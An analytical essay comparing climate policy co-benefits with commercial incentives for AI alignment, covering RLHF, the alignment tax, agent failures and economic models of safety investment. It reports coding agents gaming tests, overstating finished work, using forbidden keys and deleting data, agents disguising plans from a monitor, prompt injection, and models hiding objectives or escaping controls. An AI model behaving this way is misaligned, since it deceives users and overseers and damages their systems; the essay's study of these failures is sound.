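If people mainly worry about the cost of climate policy, a government can offer them something in return. In *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action*, Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes (2020) tested this on 2,476 Americans. Some saw packages of climate measures alone, and others saw packages that also contained economic or social programmes. According to a summary by Climate Advocacy Lab, adding a job guarantee, retraining for fossil fuel workers or unionised clean-energy jobs raised support by 6 to 14 percentage points, and none of these measures reduced Republican support. The researchers' average, quoted by Common Dreams (2020), was 12 points. Affordable housing, a $15 minimum wage and other social measures added 11 points on average, but government-run health insurance and free college lost some Republican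 support.

Gazmararian, Mildenberger and Tingley (2023) describe an experiment in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States in which support for a global climate agreement fell by 20 points when its cost rose from 1 to 2 per cent of national income. If this result can be compared with the one for a jobs programme, the programme makes up for more than half of the support lost when the cost doubles.

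Bergquist and colleagues also tried the reverse in May 2020, adding green spending to pandemic relief packages. Equitable Growth's *Americans want green spending in federal coronavirus recession relief packages* describes their survey of just over 1,000 Americans. Investment in wind and solar power raised support for the package by 8.5 points, and clean transport raised it by 6.1. Yet when asked directly whether Congress should deal with the two problems together, 58 per cent of respondents wanted it to focus on relief alone.

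A later experiment found no gain at all. Marshall, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization*, asked 2,521 American adults to rate four climate policies, including a carbon tax and a clean electricity requirement. One group saw the policies alone, and four others saw each policy joined to an addition. On a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 1 (strongly support), average support changed as follows:

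| Addition to the climate policy | Change in support |
|---|---|
| Economic redistribution | 0.00 |
| Better roads, bridges and railways | −0.01 |
| Social justice measures | −0.05 |
| A pause on new environmental regulations | −0.08 |

Only the last two changes were statistically significant. Social justice measures put conservatives off without attracting more liberals, and the pause on regulation put liberals off without attracting more conservatives. Marshall and colleagues suggest that people give more weight to the part of a package they dislike than to the part they like.

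The results probably differ from those of Bergquist and colleagues partly because the two teams added different measures to climate policy. In the later experiment, people in the redistribution group saw one of four measures: a tax rise for households earning over $400,000, monthly cash payments, a public health insurance option, or support for unions and clean-energy jobs. Only the last resembles the measures that did well in 2019, so an average over all four could hide a gain from jobs. The format also differed. Marshall and colleagues showed one simple pairing at a time, because voters seldom compare packages with many parts. Both teams found that economic measures don't drive away the political right. The evidence better supports a modest gain from jobs measures than a general rule that popular additions make climate policy popular.

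Presentation may also matter more when the policy offers a real material gain. *Climate change mitigation and workers' interests* reports that support for a Green New Deal, a large programme of public investment in clean energy and jobs, rose when people read about it as a source of economic security.

Most of these additions are closer to subsidies than to co-benefits, because cutting carbon does not create job guarantees or affordable housing. Clean-energy jobs are closer to a co-benefit, since building wind farms employs people. So the experiments are better evidence that voters respond to benefits in general than that they respond to the particular benefits of cutting carbon.

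### Living with the benefit

Carbon taxes that return their revenue to households offer one of the few chances to see how people react to a benefit they already receive. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues cite a 2022 study of such taxes in Canada and Switzerland, which found that people in both countries underestimated how much they got back. Telling them the true amount barely changed support in Switzerland and lowered it in Canada, especially among Conservative voters. The study concluded that party loyalty mostly determined what people thought of the tax.

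*The Effects of Social Protection and Social Cohesion* cites an estimate by Levi that living in a country that returns carbon tax revenue to households makes people slightly more willing to accept further increases in the tax.

Cash should be easier to notice than cleaner air. Nobody can identify the people who would have died if a coal plant had stayed open, and the air may improve for several reasons at once. If voters overlook payments into their bank accounts, they may well overlook a lower risk of heart disease too.

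Experience seems to affect support more clearly through the costs people expect. In the 20-country survey, access to public transport was one of the strongest predictors of support for climate policy, and in rich countries, people who depended on cars tended to be more opposed. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues recommend making alternatives such as public transport widely available before raising environmental taxes.

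### When the government stops counting

Cleaner air can help justify a policy even if voters don't notice it, as long as officials count its benefits. For decades, when the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed a rule that would reduce fine particles or ozone, a gas that damages the lungs, it estimated the deaths and illnesses the rule would prevent. It put a dollar value on preventing them and compared the total with the cost to industry.

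In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing air pollution. The change appeared in its *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026), which accompanied a rule on gas turbines at power plants. In a passage quoted in Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, the agency argued that its past estimates gave the public "a false sense of precision", especially now that the air is cleaner and the effects of further cuts are less certain. It said it would keep estimating the quantities of pollution and would return to dollar values once it was confident enough in the modelling. The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) reported that the new policy would cover all proposals from the agency's air office,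 including the planned repeal of limits on greenhouse gases from power plants.

The estimates are uncertain, but analysts usually handle that by giving a range. A 2024 analysis of turbine rules put the benefits at $27 million to $92 million a year, according to *EPA moves to stop considering economic benefits of cleaner air*, a news report. Resources for the Future, an environmental economics institute in Washington, objects that the new analysis leaves out the health benefits but keeps the costs to industry. Costs in dollars can't be subtracted from benefits in tonnes of pollution, so the benefits in effect count as zero.

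US law gives limited protection against this. Jeff Holmstead, a lawyer at Bracewell who ran the EPA's air office under George W. Bush, told NPR that agencies have to consider both costs and benefits, but that the courts have not settled exactly how (Bracewell, 2026).

In February 2026 the EPA also repealed its endangerment finding, the 2009 determination that greenhouse gases threaten public health, along with the limits on greenhouse gases from cars and lorries that were based on it. The agency estimated that this would save more than $1.3 trillion. *EPA Repealed the Endangerment Finding and GHG Emissions Standards for Motor Vehicles* (2026), from Harvard's environmental law programme (EELP), notes that the agency did not estimate the costs to public health and the environment. *EPA Emissions Repeal* (Jones, 2026) reports that in September the agency signed a repeal of key parts of the carbon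 standards for power plants, claiming about $310 billion in savings. That repeal soon faced a legal challenge.

Economists at Resources for the Future have since tried to supply the missing figures in *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, a 2026 series of analyses. They estimate that repealing the standards for cars and other light vehicles will cost Americans more than $800 billion over 25 years. The costs of the power plant repeal could exceed its benefits by about $1.5 trillion, not counting the harm from extra air pollution. The lost co-benefit, which is the harm from extra air pollution under both repeals, adds about $780 billion.

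The two savings the EPA claimed total about $1.6 trillion, roughly twice the lost co-benefit from cleaner air. The figures don't cover exactly the same rules, but a rough comparison suggests that counting the co-benefit would still have left the agency with about half its claimed savings. The case against the repeals is much stronger when the analysis also includes climate damage.

Better accounting might not have saved the vehicle standards. The EPA's main legal argument was that the Clean Air Act does not authorise it to set vehicle standards in response to climate change, and a larger estimate of health gains would not answer that. An administration determined to repeal the rules could have published the health figures and gone ahead. But opponents can use official estimates to argue against such a decision. Bloomberg Government's *Muting Health Costs in Air Rules Eases Deregulation* (2026)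 describes the estimates as a tool the public could use to hold the government to account.

The 2026 decisions show that a government can stop counting a benefit its country still receives. Lower emissions help Americans' lungs as much as they did in 2025, but a government that values local gains at zero can't treat them as a reason to cut carbon. The carbon price that Parry and colleagues calculated for the United States makes sense only if the government counts those gains in full. A company's managers can likewise ignore a benefit that doesn't appear in the figures they use.

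The US government has kept some clean air protections. In 2024 the EPA tightened the annual limit on fine particles from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre. A federal appeals court upheld the tighter limit in June 2026, and another court ordered the agency to decide by February 2027 which areas meet it (Jones 2026, *EPA Air Standards and Public Health Risks*). Coal plants can help meet that limit with filters alone.

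## Alignment work that makes AI products better

If customers prefer safer models, an AI company can train and sell them without first winning over voters. The best evidence that safety work can be profitable in this way comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Safety researchers developed its modern form because they worried that AI systems would pursue the wrong goals. Five years later, RLHF was making OpenAI's language models much more useful to the company's customers.

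### RLHF from 2017 to 2022

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour to get more of a numerical reward. Somebody has to write the rule that assigns the reward, and for many tasks nobody knows how. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that cleans a table. A simple rule based on the robot's sensors will often reward behaviour that satisfies the rule without doing what anyone wanted. The paper links this difficulty to wider fears that AI systems would have objectives at odds with human values.

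The team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, replaced the written rule with people's choices. Three processes ran side by side:

1. The system played a video game or controlled a simulated robot, and adjusted its behaviour to earn the highest predicted reward.
2. A person watched pairs of clips of that behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip in each pair.
3. A second neural network, the reward predictor, adjusted its scores to fit the person's choices. Those scores became the reward in the first process.

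A formula connects the scores to the choices:

chance that a person prefers clip A = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

If the two clips have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers clip A is 50 per cent. The chance rises to 73 per cent if clip A scores one point more, and to 95 per cent if it scores three points more. Training adjusts the predictor's scores until these chances fit people's actual choices as closely as possible.

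The predictor stood in for people most of the time, so people had to judge less than 1 per cent of what the system did. The system learned most of the tasks with between fifteen minutes and five hours of human time, and a simulated robot learned to do a backflip with about an hour. People had to keep judging throughout training, because otherwise the system could exploit weaknesses in the predictor. Christiano and colleagues also wanted the method to be cheap enough for practical use, so it had a commercial attraction as well as a safety motive from the start.

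OpenAI later applied RLHF to GPT-3, a language model that had learned to predict the next word of text from the internet. That is a different skill from following instructions. In one example, a user asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, and it produced a list of other story assignments. After RLHF, the model wrote the story. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, chose that example to illustrate the difference, but they also measured it. They called the new models InstructGPT, and trained them with the help of 40 contractors in three steps:

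1. Contractors wrote good answers to a set of about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. Contractors ranked different answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. A reward model learned to predict the rankings.
3. The imitating model answered about 31,000 prompts from customers, and reinforcement learning pushed it towards answers that the reward model scored highly.

The researchers then asked raters to compare answers to prompts from customers whose data they had not used in training. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. In tasks such as summarising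 a document, InstructGPT invented information in 21 per cent of its answers, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

Alignment training for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2 per cent of the computing used to train GPT-3. GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that does a thousand trillion operations a second for a day. InstructGPT's imitation step took 4.9 and its reinforcement learning took 60. These figures leave out staff, contractors and failed experiments. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who co-led the team, roughly guessed that developing InstructGPT cost 5 to 20 per cent as much as developing GPT-3. That was still good value if it helped customers more than making the model a hundred times larger, and Ouyang and colleagues concluded that investing more in alignment was then more cost-effective for their customers'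 tasks than training larger models.

The raters were contractors, and preferring a model's output is different from paying for it. But new raters who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often, and Leike reports that most of OpenAI's customers preferred it to similarly sized models without alignment training. Both models are now obsolete, but the experiment still matters because it compared models of the same design with and without that training.

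### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the performance, time or money that a developer loses by making a system aligned. According to Wiktionary, the phrase comes from a 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, the lead researcher on the 2017 paper, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Leike separates lost performance from development costs and delays to release. He suggests measuring lost performance by the extra computing a model needs to make up for it. If an aligned model must answer every question twice and keep the better answer to match the unaligned one, it needs twice the computing, so the tax is 100 per cent. He says the delay fell from about nine months for GPT-3 to about three for later models as OpenAI reused its data and code.

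RLHF lowered InstructGPT's scores on SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension, on HellaSwag, which tests common sense, and on French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues reduced these declines by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training, which teaches the model to predict ordinary text. The HellaSwag score then rose above GPT-3's, but the other scores stayed below GPT-3's.

For most customers the alignment tax was negative, because they mostly used the model for open-ended writing and brainstorming, which made up about 57 per cent of their use. Classification and question answering, which many standard tests measure, made up only about 18 per cent. A customer who only wanted to translate French might have been better off with GPT-3.

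The tax also depended on the size of the model. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports Anthropic's experiments with RLHF on models of several sizes. After the training, small models did much worse on a wide range of language tests, while models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better on questions without worked examples and about equally well on questions with them. The same training also improved the programming of models that already specialised in it, probably because they followed instructions better.

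But following instructions and refusing harmful ones are different goals. Bai and colleagues trained some reward models only on people's judgements of which answers were more helpful, and others only on judgements of which were less harmful. Each type did much worse than chance at predicting the other kind of judgement. Training on both kinds of data largely solved this problem, especially in larger models. InstructGPT had no separate training to refuse harmful requests, and when asked for toxic text, it produced much more of it than GPT-3 did. So the customers' gains in the 2022 experiment came from the model following instructions, and they are little evidence of whether refusing harmful requests is profitable.

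Refusals can drive customers away. Leike's example is DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with restrictions that also blocked some legitimate uses. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had fewer restrictions and more users, though he notes that they differed in other ways too. He thinks even a 10 per cent performance tax could be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers who buy direct access to a model can easily switch. Alignment can also still make models worse at some ordinary tasks. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) gives a case in which training a model to please people made it worse at a conversation that began with a logic puzzle about parking spaces.

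*Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk*, an essay from the research-software company Elicit, defines a windfall as an investment that a company expects to help align future, much more powerful AI and also to raise its profits within 3 to 12 months. Its first example is RLHF. An early version of GPT-4, trained only to be helpful, suggested targeted assassination as a way to slow AI progress, and OpenAI could hardly have sold that version to the public. The essay spends more time on Elicit's own product, which it calls the best example and which splits research tasks into small steps that are easier to supervise. Elicit therefore has an interest in the argument, but the essay also points out that companies choose among the windfalls they know about, and that a company that finds a new one has a reason to keep it secret. Critics of RLHF say it sped up AI development, which could harm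 everyone else.

### Failures that customers notice

Companies now sell AI agents that do long tasks, such as writing software, with little supervision. Some of these agents' failures raise safety concerns and also make the product worse.

Programmers check code with tests, small programs that run the code and compare the result with the right answer. An agent can pass a test by fixing the code, but it can also disable the test or write code that just returns the expected answer, which leaves the customer with software that appears to work but doesn't. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it is the same problem as the badly written reward for the table-cleaning robot.

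*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes this from a user's side. Greenblatt mostly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Anthropic models that newer ones have since overtaken. On very difficult tasks, they often cheated without making this clear in their reports. On large tasks, they skipped the harder parts and reported that they had finished. He built his own instructions and checks, which he estimates fixed about 80 per cent of one problem and half of another. They also slowed some of the work down, so he bore an alignment tax that the developer had not.

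Opus 4.5 tended to stop early as it neared its limit of 200,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Opus 4.6, with a limit of a million, usually kept going until it had used between 500,000 and 700,000. This helped customers with long tasks, and presumably Anthropic too, which could sell them a more useful agent. Much of the improvement came from the larger limit rather than greater honesty, although Greenblatt thinks the underlying behaviour also improved.

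Agents also overstep their instructions. Greenblatt mentions agents that used access keys they shouldn't have, deleted files and crossed security boundaries. He saw little of this himself, but Anthropic has reported it in its own models and calls it "overeagerness". In his essay *The case for AGI safety products*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, cites a Replit coding agent that deleted a database. He sees such incidents as early versions of failures that safety researchers predicted in theory. Businesses will hesitate to give an agent access to their systems if it might behave this way.

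Any AI agent that reads web pages, emails or files written by strangers is exposed to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in the text and the agent may obey it as if the user had written it. The instruction could, for example, tell the agent to send the user's private documents to another address. Because the victim is the customer, a company that makes its agents resistant to prompt injection directly improves its product.

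### Ten failures with a score

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the most systematic recent evidence that developers can cheaply reduce such failures. The study used AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to find training methods that would reduce ten failures in small open models (roughly two to seven billion parameters): sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to help with something harmful), prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and hiding uncertainty.

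Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each read earlier research, proposed a method and wrote the code. A monitoring model checked that the method did not copy answers from a stronger AI or use the test data. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip, and a separate program scored it on three to five public tests of the failure. The agents could see and build on one another's results.

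The score for each test is the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that the training closes:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

If a model rises from 0.6 to 0.7 on a test, it has closed a quarter of the gap to a perfect score of 1. Chen and colleagues combined the shares closed on each test with a geometric mean, which for two tests is the square root of their product. A method that closes 40 per cent of one gap and 10 per cent of the other scores 20 per cent. A method that makes no progress on one test scores zero overall, so an agent cannot win by doing well on a single test. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions, which limited the alignment tax.

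For all ten failures, the agents' top-ranked method beat the original model on a test the agents had never seen. The improvement held when the researchers applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In conversations where another AI deliberately tried to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better on almost every failure.

These results cover reward hacking and prompt injection in a two-billion-parameter Qwen model, and power seeking in a three-billion-parameter Llama model. Power seeking here meant taking harmful actions or secretly acquiring resources for an advantage the model didn't need, which is the closest of the ten to overstepping instructions. Anyone who runs these open models and adopts the methods gets the gains. Two of the three researchers worked at Anthropic, but the team published its code, so Anthropic shares the benefits with its competitors.

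In an experiment closer to a commercial product, Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model, designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best solution used only about 2,400 examples. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on an audit covering all ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. The agent had been optimising for that audit, which probably made its score look better than it should. Even so, if a few thousand examples can replace part of a much more expensive process, Anthropic would benefit directly from lower development costs.

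Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the ten failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 noisy scores for each failure, so some of it is luck. Five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, at about $4 an hour each, not counting the chips they use for training. Eight hours of a researcher's time costs $1,200 at the study's rate of $150 an hour.

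The agents also sometimes cheated, and monitoring caught this in 39 of the 1,601 methods they proposed. Mostly they resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, but in eight cases an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods the study reports came from cheating.

### Why companies fix what they can measure

Those low costs depend on having a test. Chen and colleagues say that agents have nothing to improve against when a failure is new, rare or still too minor to have a benchmark. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which makes each measurement slow and expensive. A company that wants a return within months will naturally start with the failures it can score in half an hour.

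Measurement also helps companies sell their products. A customer who notices that an agent cheats on tests can complain or switch to a competitor, and the company can show that its next model cheats less. If neither side can see the failure, the customer can't reward the company for fixing it. Greenblatt expects the easily noticed versions of today's problems to improve quickly for this reason. He gave about a 70 per cent chance that the exact behaviour he described would be much rarer within a year of writing, but thought similar failures would very likely persist on tasks where even experts disagree about what good work looks like.

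Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that if AI agents do alignment research that people can't reliably judge, the results may look convincing but contain serious errors that nobody spots. The developer would then be confident in a misaligned system. An incorrect fix for a measured failure is easier to catch, because the score on an unseen test doesn't improve.

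A good test makes a failure cheap to fix, but a company profits from the fix only if a paying customer cares about the failure. Businesses have good reason to care when an AI agent invents facts or leaks their data. Customers may care less about preventing jailbreaks, because the person asking for dangerous help may be the customer and the victim may be a stranger. Flattery is harder to classify, since some users enjoy it. All ten failures in the August study have tests, but fixing them is unlikely to be equally profitable.

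### Is alignment the main obstacle to selling agents?

Some participants in online AI safety forums argue that alignment now limits the commercial value of agents. Leventov, in *Roman Leventov's Shortform*, says that coding agents can already work for a long time without getting stuck, but don't go in the direction he wants. He supervises them closely because his standards for good software are hard to put into words. He concludes that alignment, rather than capability, holds agents back, and predicts that solving this will make them far more useful, as RLHF did for chatbots.

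*The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) argues that safe, advanced AI may not cost more than unsafe AI of equal ability. It reports a survey of more than a hundred alignment researchers, about 65 per cent of whom disagreed that advancing AI's abilities and aligning it are mutually exclusive goals. A comment on Hobbhahn's essay describes a possible cycle in which alignment work makes AI more reliable and easier to control, companies earn more from it, and they then invest more in alignment.

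The usual objection is that a company could instead spend the money on making its model more capable, cheaper or more engaging, which may earn more. This objection is stronger for a chatbot that competes for people's attention than for an agent that does office work, because a business wants the agent to do what it was asked and has little use for an engaging one. Companies have also already spent heavily on raw performance, so the next improvement there may cost more than a neglected improvement in reliability.

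Another commenter on Hobbhahn's essay doubts that such work counts as safety work, because a tool sold as a safety monitor may simply make AI reliable enough for commercial use, and a company that cared nothing about safety would build it too. Hobbhahn answers that such tools would make ordinary developers more productive without doing much to advance the most capable models. He accepts that safety products are a bad idea wherever the market rewards something other than lowering extreme risks. He thinks monitoring is the area where market demand is most likely to match the goal of lowering those risks, but says nobody has yet verified this in practice.

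The disagreement is partly about what counts as alignment. An agent that can't work out Leventov's unspoken taste may lack ability rather than be misaligned. Greenblatt admits that many of his examples could be failures of ability or of alignment. But when he asked an agent whether it had completed all its instructions, it typically said immediately that it hadn't. It had this information but left it out of its report, which is better evidence of misalignment than a mistake would be.

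The evidence supports the claim that misalignment is a serious commercial problem for agents, but the claim that it is the main one rests mostly on the experience of a few demanding users. Greenblatt pushes agents to their limits and expects these problems to be less common in closely supervised software work. Some people told him that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was less sloppy and oversold its work less, but was also less competent at loosely specified tasks. Customers choosing between agents would have to weigh reliability against ability, and neither clearly matters more.

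Greenblatt concludes that commercial incentives might help a lot without solving the problem, because they don't strongly reward good work on questions that are confusing and hard to check. He also argues that if companies are going to fix an agent's sloppy coding anyway, a researcher who cares about safety adds little by fixing it for them and should work on failures that customers don't see.

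## How much AI safety the market pays for

When a power company closes a coal plant, people downwind breathe cleaner air and have fewer heart attacks, but the company earns nothing from their better health. It has no financial reason to consider that benefit until a government imposes a tax, a limit or a fine. The incentive therefore depends on politics, and a government can lose interest in the benefit, as the EPA did when it stopped putting a dollar value on cleaner air.

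An AI company that makes its model more reliable can charge more for it or sell more of it. It doesn't need voters or a ministry to approve the work, and a change of government doesn't take away the reward. The benefit is also easier to measure, because sales appear in the company's accounts, while an environment ministry has to estimate how many deaths climate policy prevents and put a monetary value on them.

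However, a company takes far fewer people into account than a government does. If a fraudster uses a chatbot to write an email that tricks a pensioner out of her savings, the company's sales figures don't reflect her loss, because the fraudster is its customer and she isn't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same market failure for fake intimate images.

A government would gain from a rule that makes models refuse to write scam emails, because the potential victims include its own citizens, such as pensioners. It would gain even if no other country adopted such a rule and its ministers never thought about catastrophe. The same goes for rules that protect medical records or hospital computers. These benefits are like the cleaner air that comes from cutting carbon emissions, because they come soon and go mostly to the country that acts. The government can also apply its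 rules to every company that sells in the country, including foreign ones.

Safer AI models can reduce fraud in a country, as cutting carbon emissions can clean its air, but the link is imperfect in both cases. A fraudster abroad can use a model from a company that does no business in the victim's country, just as smoke can cross a border. A ministry that only wants less fraud can also order banks to check large transfers without making the models safer, just as a scrubber can clean the air without cutting carbon emissions.

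### A provider and its competing clients

Tsoy works out how much safety training companies would do for profit alone. One company, the provider, sells access to a language model to several competing client firms, such as travel agencies. The model lowers each client's costs but also causes accidents, such as bad advice or abusive language, which cost the client reputation or fines. The provider loses nothing directly when an accident happens, because Tsoy assumes that nobody can easily hold it responsible for what clients do with its model. The companies move in this order:

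1. The provider decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each client bargains with the provider over the fee for access.
3. Each client decides how much further training to do with its own data.
4. The clients decide how much to sell, and the total on the market sets their prices.

The effect of training appears in the client's cost of producing one unit:

cost per unit = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

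n is the number of training examples from the provider and k is the number from the client. The cost with a perfectly trained model is a, and b sets how expensive accidents are. The exponent β controls how fast the cost of accidents falls as training grows. If β is 0.5, four times as much training halves that cost. The exponent ρ, which lies between 0 and 1, discounts the provider's examples because they fit a client's business less well than the client's own. If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 examples from the provider are worth 100 from the client.

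A client adds training examples until the next one would cost more than it saves. This sets a target for total training, and the client fills whatever gap the provider leaves. If the target is 1,000 examples and the provider's work is equivalent to 300 examples, the client adds 700. If the provider's work is equivalent to 400, the client adds 600, and the product is no safer. The client free-rides completely until the provider's work alone exceeds the target.

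Competition leads clients to aim for more training. A client with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it sells more and its rivals sell less. By Tsoy's formulas, if five clients sell fairly similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and one cuts its accident costs, $57 of every $100 it gains comes out of its rivals' profits, and $43 is new profit for the industry. If the five acted as one company, they would not count the $57 as a gain, and with β at 1, each would aim for about a third less training.

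The extra training is good for the public, but more competitors don't always bring more safety. Each additional rival also reduces a client's sales, so the client gains less from avoiding accidents. In the same example, going from two clients to five lowers each one's target by about 17 per cent.

Tsoy also compares the clients' choice with the amount of training that would be best for companies and consumers together, since consumers gain when lower costs bring lower prices. With five clients, each trains about 3 per cent less than that amount, and with ten, about 3 per cent more. But this benchmark leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers. If a customer misses a refund because of a chatbot's bad advice, it includes only the damage to the travel agency's reputation. The amount of training that is best for everyone is therefore higher than Tsoy's benchmark, and the market may fall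 short of it even where rivalry is strong.

The provider's training helps every client at once, so a given amount of training is worth more when the provider has more clients. But the provider pays for the training before negotiating fees, so each client can bargain for a share of the gain. A provider that bears the whole cost and keeps half the gain will train too little. With flat subscription fees and ρ at 0.5, it does only a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry, as long as the clients are still adding their own.

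In that case the clients make up the difference, and the product is just as safe, but at greater expense. Safety suffers when the provider does all the training and the clients add nothing. The clients would together pay for more safety, but each negotiates its fee alone, which Tsoy describes as a collective-action problem. Strong competition among the clients can offset this problem, because each will pay for an advantage over the others, even though the industry as a whole doesn't need it. Tsoy therefore concludes only that the provider may invest too little.

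Providers also invest less in safety when they charge by the token than when they charge a flat subscription. A fee for each token makes every sale more expensive for the client, which then uses the model less, so the provider earns less from safety. Developers who buy direct access to a model commonly pay by the token.

A government can raise b in the same formula by fining companies for accidents, so they train more. The fine could make them account for the pensioner's loss, much as a pollution tax makes a power company account for the harm to its neighbours' health. In Tsoy's analysis, requiring a minimum level of safety never lowers total safety, whether the requirement applies to the provider's model or the client's finished product. But if the minimum is very strict, clients may give up the model or the provider may leave the market. A subsidy raises both training and profits, but taxpayers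 have to fund it.

Tsoy does not test any of this against data, and the main analysis has only one provider, so clients have no rival model to switch to. The larger gap is that Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk. The formula describes mistakes that happen often enough for their number to fall smoothly as training data grow, which is not true of a disaster that has never happened. It also applies only if someone in the supply chain bears the cost of the harm. If a disaster did $1 trillion of harm and the company responsible was worth $100 billion, the company could lose at most $100 billion, a tenth of the damage, even if it were fined.

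### When a weak rule makes products less safe

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) are less optimistic about minimum standards, finding that weak ones can backfire. They also study a provider and the client companies that adapt its model, but in their game the government moves first, setting a minimum level of safety for the provider, the client or both. The provider and client then agree how to split the revenue, the provider does its safety work, and the client adds more.

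In the simplest version of their model, safety is a single number that customers pay for. Suppose each unit of safety brings in $4, which two companies split equally, and each company's cost in dollars is the square of the number of units it adds, so one unit costs $1 and two cost $4. With no regulation, each company adds one unit. The product reaches a safety level of 2, and each company receives $4, spends $1 and keeps $3.

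Now the government requires the client's finished product, which is already at 2, to reach at least 1.6. The provider knows that the client must reach 1.6 even without help, so it does no safety work and keeps $3.20, half of the $6.40 in revenue, instead of the $3 it kept before. The client has to add all 1.6 units itself at a cost of $2.56, and it keeps 64 cents. The rule has lowered safety from 2 to 1.6. A minimum of 1.4 would have changed nothing, because half of $5.60 is less than the $3 the provider already had.

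Laufer and colleagues find that a weak rule on clients alone can backfire in this way whenever the provider would otherwise have done some safety work and the client would have made a profit. They propose regulating both companies. If the government requires 1.2 units of safety from the provider and 2.4 in the finished product, each company adds 1.2 units, spends $1.44 and keeps $3.36. Safety and both profits are higher than with no rule, because each company is willing to do more when it can count on the other to do its share.

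Tsoy found no backfiring, and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The timing of the bargain probably matters most. In Laufer and colleagues' 2025 game, the provider and client fix their shares before either starts work, so the provider gets no reward for saving the client effort. In Tsoy's game, they agree the fee after the provider has finished its training. A model that saves the client work then earns the provider a higher fee, and a provider that dropped its safety work would lose money.

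A lab that releases a finished model and sells access to it is closer to Tsoy's case. A long partnership with a fixed share of revenue is closer to the case Laufer and colleagues study. In such partnerships, governments should be careful about regulating only the bank or hospital that uses the model, which will be tempting because that is where they see the victims. Neither paper helps much with catastrophes. Laufer and colleagues' paper, for example, combines every kind of harm into one number.

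### What Anthropic tells its investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed a prospectus, the document in which a company planning to sell shares to the public describes its business and its risks. The prospectus has to warn buyers about anything that could cost them money, so its list of risks is a good guide to which harms an AI company expects to pay for. That list is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in the filing Meta made before it went public, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

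Anthropic tells investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes other warnings about systems that act harmfully without human intervention and people who use Anthropic's models to write malware or attack infrastructure. The company also warns that a catastrophic incident could cause more damage than any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, could cover. Losses on that scale would fall largely on the victims, while shareholders could lose at most what they had invested.

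One of Anthropic's warnings concerns its own use of Claude, which writes a large and growing share of the company's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research. Nolan reports the company as saying that misaligned models could sabotage that work, plant weaknesses in its systems or in future models, or escape its controls. Anthropic adds that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, for example by hiding their objectives, so its ability to measure alignment may decline.

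This gives an AI company a private return from alignment that doesn't depend on outside customers, because the company uses its own product heavily. A model that quietly corrupts its maker's research is also close to the failures that worry safety researchers most, so this return may extend to failures nearer to catastrophe than those covered by Tsoy's accident costs. But the company gains only from fixing problems it can detect, and Anthropic expects detection to get harder.

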